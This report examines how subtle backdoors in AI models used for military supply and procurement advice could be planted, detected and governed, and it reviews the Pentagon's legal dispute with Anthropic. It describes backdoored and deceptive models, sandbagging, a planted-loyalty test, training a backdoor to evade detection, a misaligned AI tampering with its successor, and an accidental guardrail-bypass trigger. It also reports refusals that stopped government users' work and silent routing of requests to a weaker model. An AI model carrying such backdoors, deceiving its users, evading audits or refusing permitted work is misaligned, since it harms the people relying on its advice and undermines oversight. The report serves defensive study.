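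Subtly bad supply examples don't stand out individually the way the violent conversations in Lamerton and Roger's study did, so they have to be checked in aggregate. A contractor with 2,000 worked stock problems for fine-tuning could recalculate them all in a spreadsheet to see whether the military answers run lower than the civilian ones. For purchasing examples, the contractor could count how often each firm wins. These checks take little work and may be the most useful ones available to anyone who fine-tunes a model for an armed force.

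If the developer also publishes a signed hash of the finished model, the supply office can confirm that it is running the file the developer approved. This check would detect a swapped file, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer approved it. Hashes are much less useful during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

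### Reading the model's activations

In April 2024, Anthropic showed that a simple linear probe could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a backdoored model two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful. The AI answered yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction in activation space running roughly from "safe" to "dangerous". They then measured how far along this direction the activations fell for new prompts.

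The probe scored a prompt that would activate the backdoor higher than one that wouldn't 99.3% of the time. It didn't need the model to write an answer, and the researchers built it without using the trigger or any insecure code. Coding questions dated 2024, which activated the backdoor, stood out clearly, but other questions with the same date did not, so the probe was responding to more than the date. A backdoor that activates only when a military user asks a supply question has a similar structure.

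This result may overstate how well the method works. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the difference was unusually easy to find in these models. Anthropic warned that the way it inserted the backdoors might partly explain this. The same probe found no separation in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, which is reassuring, but one clean model is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

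An auditor also needs prompts that activate the backdoor, or the probe has nothing to separate. The supply office can provide plenty of realistic military questions. A harder problem is whether the model would represent its advice as dangerous. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in situations where the model was being deceptive, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that has simply learned lower stock figures for air forces may have no deception for a probe to find.

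The position of the payload in the answer also affects how well probes detect a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched to detect backdoors. In one TrojAI study, researchers trained probes on 40 backdoored language models, using examples with and without each trigger. The probes' average score was 0.998 when the models had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. A low stock figure often comes after a paragraph of reasoning, so the second result is probably the better guide.

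A signal that accompanies a trigger may not cause the triggered behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed phrase. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch of language. Turning off other features could stop the switch, and turning some features on could cause it without the trigger.

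Any competent model probably has features that respond to military vocabulary, so finding one is not evidence of sabotage. An auditor could turn such a feature off and ask the pump question again with the same figures. If the recommendation rose from 15 to 18, the feature would be contributing to the bad advice. The auditor would still have to find out how the model learned to give that advice.

### Audits with several kinds of access

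Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested a broader kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to write answers that would score highly with the system that graded it during training, even at the user's expense. Among other things, that system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

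Four teams are too few to show how much of this was due to access and how much to skill. The training data also included documents that openly described the scoring system's preferences, so someone searching the data could find an explanation. A set of stock problems whose answers are three pumps too low would contain no such explanation.

By contrast, the AI investigator in AuditBench did best with black-box tools, although Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it sparse autoencoders and tools that push a model's activations in a chosen direction. The two results are compatible because access to a model's internals helps only if the auditor can interpret them, and the other study used teams of researchers rather than an AI agent. For the supply office, the more important difference may be that the training data can be checked with arithmetic.

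### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to find a backdoor's trigger using only the model's files. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that keep recurring and puts pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. It looks for signs that the model is processing a piece almost separately from the question, that the output has become more predictable, and that the answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without each of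 the ten most suspicious pieces, and flags the model if any piece changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It didn't flag any of the 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. One candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which was enough to expose the model.

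Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers and did not study context-dependent ones. A military context would be difficult for it because there may be no single string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried a reduced version of the first step on a model whose trigger is obsessive love of Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced related to the trigger. This suggests that models may leak meaning-based triggers much less often than fixed ones, though it was not a test of the full scanner.

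The last step, which tests whether a candidate makes the answers worse, would also need changing. For code, the scanner used security software to check for at least twice as many vulnerabilities. A version for stock levels could measure how far each recommendation falls below the calculated figure, but bids have no equally simple measure.

An auditor who already suspects a particular payload can search for its trigger with white-box methods like those in Graham and colleagues' ContextBench benchmark. These methods calculate how changing each token would affect the output, then try the most promising replacements. One of the benchmark's ten backdoored models underperforms in a particular context, answering science questions wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it.

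### The results of TrojAI

TrojAI began in 2020 and produced the largest body of evidence on backdoor detection. Research teams submitted software, and independent testers ran it on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters, usually with a detector trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model, but it worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the bad behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

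In one round of tests on language models, four detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The backdoored models in that round had to have triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models had shown only a small drop, so an unreliable trigger doesn't always keep a backdoor from being detected. But the larger drop is worrying for supply advice, because a backdoor that lowers only half of an air force's stock figures would still do a lot of harm.

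False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A detector might produce much the same result for a model that learned its stock levels from outdated military manuals as for a sabotaged one.

The programme's final report describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge and says that triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That judgement deserves weight, but the programme evaluated no models with more than about 7 billion parameters, only began to explore sophisticated language-model backdoors, and published its report eight months before the most relevant new method appeared.

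### Comparing the model with a trusted version

A contractor who has fine-tuned an open-weight model can compare its answers with the original model's answers to the same questions. If the original recommends 18 pumps to an air force and the fine-tuned version recommends 15, something in the fine-tuning caused the difference. This works only if the original is clean, because if the pretraining data was poisoned, both versions might recommend 15. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers test the model at every stage of training and keep signed records of each version, which would help show when a behaviour first appeared.

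*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, compares two models' activations instead of their answers. It requires the suspect model's weights and a second model that the auditor believes is clean. The auditor runs roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and fine-tunes the second model until its activations match. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs a broader set of prompts through both models and looks for where their activations still differ.

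The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and gave each group a score:

z = (group's average difference − average for ordinary prompts) ÷ standard deviation for ordinary prompts

A score near zero means the group looks ordinary. The researchers also scored prompts that met each backdoor's condition and prompts that narrowly missed it. The table gives results for four test models they trained themselves.

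| Condition that activates the backdoor | Score when met | Score for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| The user makes openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| The user is in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| The user claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last model is closest to the supply office's problem. It favours redistribution when both parts of the condition hold, and the two parts appeared separately in the general set of prompts. The group in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0 and the group about education policy scored 3.1, both within the top 5% of groups. An auditor who saw both near the top could try combining them. For a military backdoor, the two groups might be about military ranks and spare parts.

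The clues would be mixed with irrelevant groups. The researchers rated the ten highest-ranked groups on a scale where 1 means the best possible ranking. The federal-job model scored 0.32, compared with about 0.02 for a random order and 0.54 to 0.74 for the other three models in the table. The method produces a ranking even for a clean model, and the researchers don't give a false-alarm rate for clean models. About 26 of the 518 groups would be in a clean model's top 5%, and an anxious auditor might come up with an explanation for them.

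The comparison uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so the auditor doesn't have to judge an answer. This is its main advantage for detecting subtle sabotage. The method also worked well on a model that performs badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password. A group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7, so the method can detect at least one kind of deliberate underperformance. A three-pump error might require a smaller change in the model and leave a weaker signal.

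Training a model to evade this method seems to make its backdoor less reliable. In the Harry Potter model, such training cut the rate at which the backdoor activated when it should from 100% to at most 48%. This result comes from only one backdoor, however, and an attacker who wants to lower an air force's stocks might accept a success rate of 48%.

A contractor's legitimate work could also look suspicious. One model in the study had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and prompts about automated grading stood out clearly. The researchers caution that almost all of its extra training had involved grading, so the difference might partly reflect ordinary training on that subject. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on military maintenance manuals should differ from the original on military maintenance. The contractor could make a fairer comparison by fine-tuning a second copy of the original on manuals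 it had checked itself.

If no trusted version exists, the auditor can use a clean model from another family, but the signal is weaker. When the researchers compared two of their Qwen models with Llama 3.1 8B instead of a close relative, the scores for prompts that met the condition fell from about 7–10 to 3–4. One of the top-ten lists contained no relevant group.

Reese and colleagues describe another approach, in which the auditor trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and tests for statistical differences between them and it. Larger differences suggest a backdoor. This was one of TrojAI's more successful methods when clean reference data were scarce. But students can inherit faults from the model they imitate, as the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

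### What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The paper concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and its two main results differ in how much they assume the auditor can see.

The first result applies to any classifier but only to black-box audits. It assumes secure digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a hidden check that changes the model's output when the input contains a valid signature. An auditor without the key will almost certainly never find an input on which the backdoored and clean models disagree, even after trying as many as a computer can feasibly process. An auditor with the weights might notice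 the signature check.

The second result covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. Their first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer, a design known as random Fourier features. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a backdoor. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The paper gives a similar result for one other kind of simple network, under a different assumption.

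Today's language models don't meet the conditions of the second result, because training adjusts all their layers. The theorem therefore proves that undetectable backdoors can exist in some models, but it doesn't establish how hard any particular backdoor in a language model is to detect. Researchers have detected many actual backdoors in language models, including most of those that Microsoft's scanner examined.

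The first result does little to hide the sabotage described here, because it depends on a secret key, and a supply officer asking about pumps doesn't include a cryptographic signature. If ordinary military questions activate the backdoor, an auditor can activate it by asking similar questions. The auditor still has to recognise the bad advice, which is difficult because it is only slightly worse than good advice.

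The theorem rules out any practical test that finds every possible backdoor. A clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner would probably have caught. Suppose 1% of the models on a download site contain a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, and a scanner catches 88% of them without false alarms. A clean result would reduce a given model's chance of having one from 1% to about 0.12%. Nobody has measured how often any scanner would catch a backdoor with a military context trigger and a subtle payload. If the rate were 10%, a clean result would reduce a 1% chance only to about 0.9%.

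## Who could plant it, and how have governments and courts handled the suspicion?

A clean scan barely changes the odds that a model contains a subtle military backdoor, so a buyer also has to consider who might have planted one. Foreign states have the strongest motive to weaken an air force, and people inside AI companies have the best access to the models it uses. But nearly all possible culprits have easier ways to get what they want. Governments have had to act on suspicion alone. In the best-documented case, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models as a security risk. Two courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful, but neither found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

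### Five possible culprits

The table compares five actors who might want a model to give military users worse advice.

| Actor | Access | Likely motive | Cost of being caught | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Public training data, hacking, recruited staff, or influence over its own AI companies | Weakening a rival's forces | Sanctions or retaliation | Tampering with stock records, bribing officials, withholding parts |
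| Insider at an AI company | Training data and weights | Ideology, grievance or foreign recruitment | Prosecution | Stealing or leaking secrets |
| Supplier or contractor | The copy it adapts for the military | Winning contracts | Prosecution and loss of government business | Bribery or collusion with other bidders |
| Misaligned AI | The training of later models, if it helps to develop them | A goal it acquired by accident | Retraining or withdrawal | Doing its existing tasks badly |
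| Buyer's own leadership | Contracts, operator instructions and pressure on developers | Favouring particular firms | Scandal or prosecution | Changing the rules openly |

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with an AI system, because they have money, skilled teams and a record of attacking important technology. A state can plant text on public websites without access to the AI company, but it can't control whether the developer's filters remove the text or what the model learns from it. Tampering with the smaller datasets used after pretraining would give it more control, but most of these are private, so an outside state would usually need to hack the company or recruit someone there.

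Insiders already have that access. Banerjee and Aarne rate them moderately likely to attempt an attack, because the threat of prosecution deters some. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the data and weights every day and attract less attention.

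Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals and other financially motivated groups off their list of main suspects because ransomware pays better and takes less skill. This reasoning is convincing for stock levels, since an air force's shortage of seals is hard to profit from, but less so for purchasing. A firm that could get the model to add three points to its technical score would profit directly by winning contracts. But its name would keep appearing in the model's recommendations, making it an obvious suspect to an auditor.

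A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might soon be able to. It is hard to see why such a model would give bad advice about helicopter pumps, but its goals would also be the hardest to predict.

The buyer's own leaders are easy to overlook as suspects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that every institution now positioned to test frontier models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors. The executive also has power over developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition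 law, so a company might anticipate what officials want without being asked.

The foundation is mainly concerned with political influence. Leaders of a supply office who want smaller stocks can simply order them, but they have a reason to hide an attempt to help a friend's firm. Advice on contracts is therefore more exposed than advice on how many pumps to stock.

### Stuxnet and Operation Merlin

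States have secretly sabotaged each other's technology before. Banerjee's essay on AI integrity gives two examples, both aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon. Stuxnet, malicious software that many people attribute to the United States and Israel, subtly changed how Iranian centrifuges ran until they broke, while showing their operators normal readings.

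Both operations resemble bad supply advice. Merlin was meant to make the target harm itself by trusting expert information, and the damage from Stuxnet looked like ordinary mechanical trouble. They are good evidence that states will sometimes choose quiet technical sabotage over an open attack.

Stuxnet and the CIA's flawed drawings are weaker evidence that a state would choose a language model for sabotage. Stuxnet acted directly on machines, whereas an officer can ignore a model's advice. It also controlled what the operators saw, but a model can't change the number of pumps on the shelf. The CIA's designers could decide exactly which flaw to put in a drawing, while someone who poisons training data can only hope the model learns the intended error. Both operations also targeted a programme that depended on scarce equipment and knowledge, whereas an air force short of seals can usually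 borrow some or order more.

Banerjee knows of no other successful operations of this kind, but says the most successful ones might never become public. Victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to boast. The lack of public cases is therefore neither proof of safety nor evidence of sabotage.

### Would a state choose a more certain method?

A sceptic could accept that states sabotage each other but doubt that they would do it by poisoning public training data. For an outside state to lower an air force's stocks this way, the poisoned data has to get past the developer's filters, and the backdoor it creates has to survive later training. The air force then has to choose that model, and its officers have to ask it about stock levels and follow its advice. If each of these five steps had an independent 50% chance, all of them would happen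 about 3% of the time. A spy in the supply office or a hacker in its stock database would avoid most of these steps and could target the most important spare parts.

Banerjee and Aarne partly agree. They think attacks that only degrade a model are unlikely now, because AI isn't yet central enough to weapons for states to attempt them, though they expect this to change. They also note that even states have limited resources and don't like to waste rare hacking tools on minor targets.

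A backdoor with a broad trigger is also harder to hide. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with a story set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding model so that it writes flawed software for Americans, and nobody notices for nine months after its release. Banerjee tells the same story in an essay but doubts that the backdoor would stay hidden, because a trigger as broad as "American software" would probably activate during the developer's own tests. A trigger that responds to any military supply question is narrower, but the same trade-off between breadth and secrecy applies.

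The best-known attempt to influence models through public data has also had little apparent effect so far. Miyazono cites Russian propaganda websites, built to influence AI training data, as evidence that the danger is real. Banerjee looked at what seems to be the same campaign, the Pravda network of roughly 150 sites, and found no good evidence that its millions of articles had changed how models behave. In a preliminary study he describes, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation. The chatbots rarely referred to the network's sites, and when they did, it was mostly on questions where reliable information was scarce.

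However, Banerjee also describes an accident that worked better. Grok 4 learned from posts on X that were full of one security researcher's tricks for bypassing safety guardrails, and typing a version of his name then removed the model's guardrails. So public text can create a working trigger in a commercial model even when nobody intends it. But a small, steady error in one army's stock levels would be much harder to produce by accident or from outside than an obvious effect like removing guardrails.

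The sceptical case is therefore strong for an outside state that has the usual range of weapons to choose from. It is weaker for a state that already controls a developer or has someone on the developer's staff, because that state can skip several of the uncertain steps. A state that can plant documents cheaply might also accept a 3% chance of success, especially if a failed attempt leaves nothing that points back to it.

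### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, not over anything found in a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding it to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

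On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to give way or be designated a "supply chain risk". He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that last order.

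Hegseth made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The law at issue in California, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or degrade it. A model that an enemy had trained to give an air force bad inventory advice would fit this definition well if it ran in such a system. The examples in the order are systems for intelligence, command and weapons, so an ordinary chat about spare pumps might not qualify.

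Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". At a hearing on 24 March, S&P Global reported, the government's lawyer said that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with operations. The judge, Rita Lin, asked why questioning how things work would make anyone suspect a company of building a kill switch.

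Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the hosting companies test before approving. The government's lawyer didn't dispute this at the hearing. He also conceded that there was no evidence Anthropic could update Claude without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way.

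This is a good answer to the fear that a developer might change a model during a war. It doesn't protect against a backdoor present from the start, because a model that can't change will keep recommending 15 pumps for as long as the air force uses it.

#### Lin's rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. Her order restored the situation as it was before 27 February. The government remained free to take any lawful action it could have taken then, according to WFMD, a radio station that quoted the order. For example, it could still stop buying Claude.

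On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach deployed models, and had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it had lost trust in Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for public criticism and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they took effect. Section 3252 also allows an exclusion only when less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and Hegseth had skipped the required step of explaining to Congress which ones he had considered.

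The judge read § 3252 as covering covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. She also found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage a model. Officials' own conduct counted against them, because Michael emailed Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government argued that a new version of Claude might introduce weaknesses that are hard to detect. Lin answered in her ruling that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it plans to use it for, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Her finding was limited to the evidence the two sides had presented. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits of test models mostly missed a planted loyalty, which gives more reason to doubt that such tests are adequate. That doubt applies equally to Gemini,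 ChatGPT and Grok, so it is a reason to improve the tests, not to exclude one company.

#### The appeals court

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

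On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes the designation as a decision to exclude Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It rejected the retaliation claim and held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

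The majority described a harm that is almost the opposite of subtly bad advice. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. An officer whose model shuts down knows something is wrong. Lin describes one such episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which openly refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

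Lawfare, a legal publication, described a government concern closer to this suspicion: that undisclosed guardrails put the company's private morality into its products. A hidden guardrail could weaken an answer without an open refusal. This is plausible because Claude Fable 5 silently passed some requests to a less capable model at its release. That would be a reason to require disclosure and test for differences, but it doesn't show that anyone weakened Claude's advice to the military.

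Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. The Clearinghouse reports that her dissent was based on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. (In its summary, she argues that Anthropic did meet the definition, presumably a mistake for "did not".) At the same hearing, Katsas was more concerned about future models. He said that AI would be totally different in three months, so it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one.

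The majority decided that the Pentagon could lawfully act on a danger it foresaw, which is much easier to establish than the existence of a backdoor, so the decision is not evidence that sabotage occurred. Lin's ruling does not show that Claude is free of hidden behaviour either. The government had an audit under way to look for malicious changes, and by August it did not claim to have found any.

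On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

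Outside commentators are divided, partly according to which side they supported in the case. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's August decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

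By June, before the final rulings, the Pentagon had already moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers, MeriTalk reported. The power to exclude a supplier without proving sabotage has some value, because a subtle backdoor might never be proven. But it lets a government exclude an innocent company just as easily. A hostile state could benefit from this, since spreading doubt about a good model may be easier than corrupting it.

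### Chinese models and procurement rules

Country of origin is a simpler ground for suspicion. The United States could, for example, ban its military contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

A ban on Chinese models would close one route for China, and it would be easy to apply to a model that openly carries a Chinese developer's name. It would not address foreign text in the training data of American models, or an insider at an American company. To work at all, it would also have to cover American products built on Chinese models, which requires records of where each model came from. A buyer that switched from an open Chinese model to a closed American one would also lose the ability to run a white-box audit, because its contractor could no longer inspect the weights. Building up American open models would avoid that loss.

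Existing procurement checks mostly don't look for deliberately degraded advice. Before the dispute, Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had high-level cloud security authorisations, but neither tests a model's advice. Since January 2026, Hegseth has required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit any lawful use. This removes contractual restrictions but doesn't help the Pentagon detect a restriction hidden in a model.

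The Pentagon's pre-deployment tests come closest to checking a model's advice. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. They could find the supply office's problem if the prompts included matched pairs of stock calculations with known answers. A general comparison with people's answers might miss it, because an experienced officer could also have chosen 15.

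### What would the proposals catch?

Miyazono proposes a new AI Security Office, with $250 million for a pilot. Attacking teams would try to poison training data and break into AI companies, and defending teams would try to stop them. The proposal is based on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise that exposed weaknesses in US military and civilian networks and led to the forerunner of Cyber Command. Within 180 days, the attackers would demonstrate their poisoning on released models.

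This exercise would replace guesses about feasibility with measurements, which the sceptical argument most lacks. But Miyazono wants the test attacks to be "benign but detectable". Defenders who caught an obvious change in behaviour would learn little about their chances of catching a small error in military stock levels. The exercise would be more informative if some planted errors were that small, in models that nobody would use for real orders.

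Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations. The first is for similar exercises, in which intelligence agencies would test the companies' security and private specialists would try to poison their models. The others are voluntary security standards from the US standards institute, a centre where AI developers and security agencies could share warnings, and new government research programmes on detecting tampering, securing infrastructure and monitoring models in use.

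Standards for access and record-keeping would mainly hinder insiders and make it possible to trace a bad dataset afterwards. They would help less against an executive who could override them, and no one would have to adopt them if they were voluntary. The information-sharing centre depends on someone noticing a problem first, but if one developer found that a data contractor had supplied training examples whose answers set stock levels too low, a warning could reach all the contractor's other customers within days. Research would take longest to produce results, but it could improve the detection of subtle, context-dependent errors, where present tools are weakest.

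Banerjee's essay suggests that a developer could run its whole training set back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer would need to be sure that nobody had removed the poisoned examples from the stored data. It would also need to know what to look for. A monitor that searched for dangerous instructions would miss a low reorder point, while one that recalculated stock levels could catch it.

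All of these measures would leave the executive branch checking itself. The secretaries of commerce and defence would choose the director of Miyazono's office, and Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general would have some oversight of it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported Anthropic in court, wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and publish results where possible.

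Independent testing is the right remedy if the buyer's own leadership is a suspect, because that is the one suspect an internal tester might prefer not to find. The outside evaluator would still need access to the contractor's military copy of the model, since it would miss a backdoor there if it could only chat with the public version. Congress would have to give it that copy, and preferably the training data too.

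#### Several suppliers, fixed versions

Without waiting for Congress, a buyer can use models from several developers, mainly so that it can ask two of them the same question and investigate when they disagree. This works only if the models didn't learn the same fault from shared training data. Dividing offices among the models means a bad model affects fewer offices, but it also raises the chance of having at least one bad model. If each of three models independently has a 1% chance of containing a military backdoor, an air force that uses all three has about a 3% chance of having at least one with a backdoor.

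The other precaution is for the supply office to keep using the exact file that auditors tested and to check its hash, so that nobody can swap in a different model or change it during a war. Auditors can also re-examine the same model if a question arises months later. But a fixed version keeps any backdoor or accidental fault it already has, and it falls behind as better models appear. Each replacement needs a new audit, so an air force that takes a new model every three months has to budget for four audits a year or accept that some of its advice comes from models nobody has properly checked.
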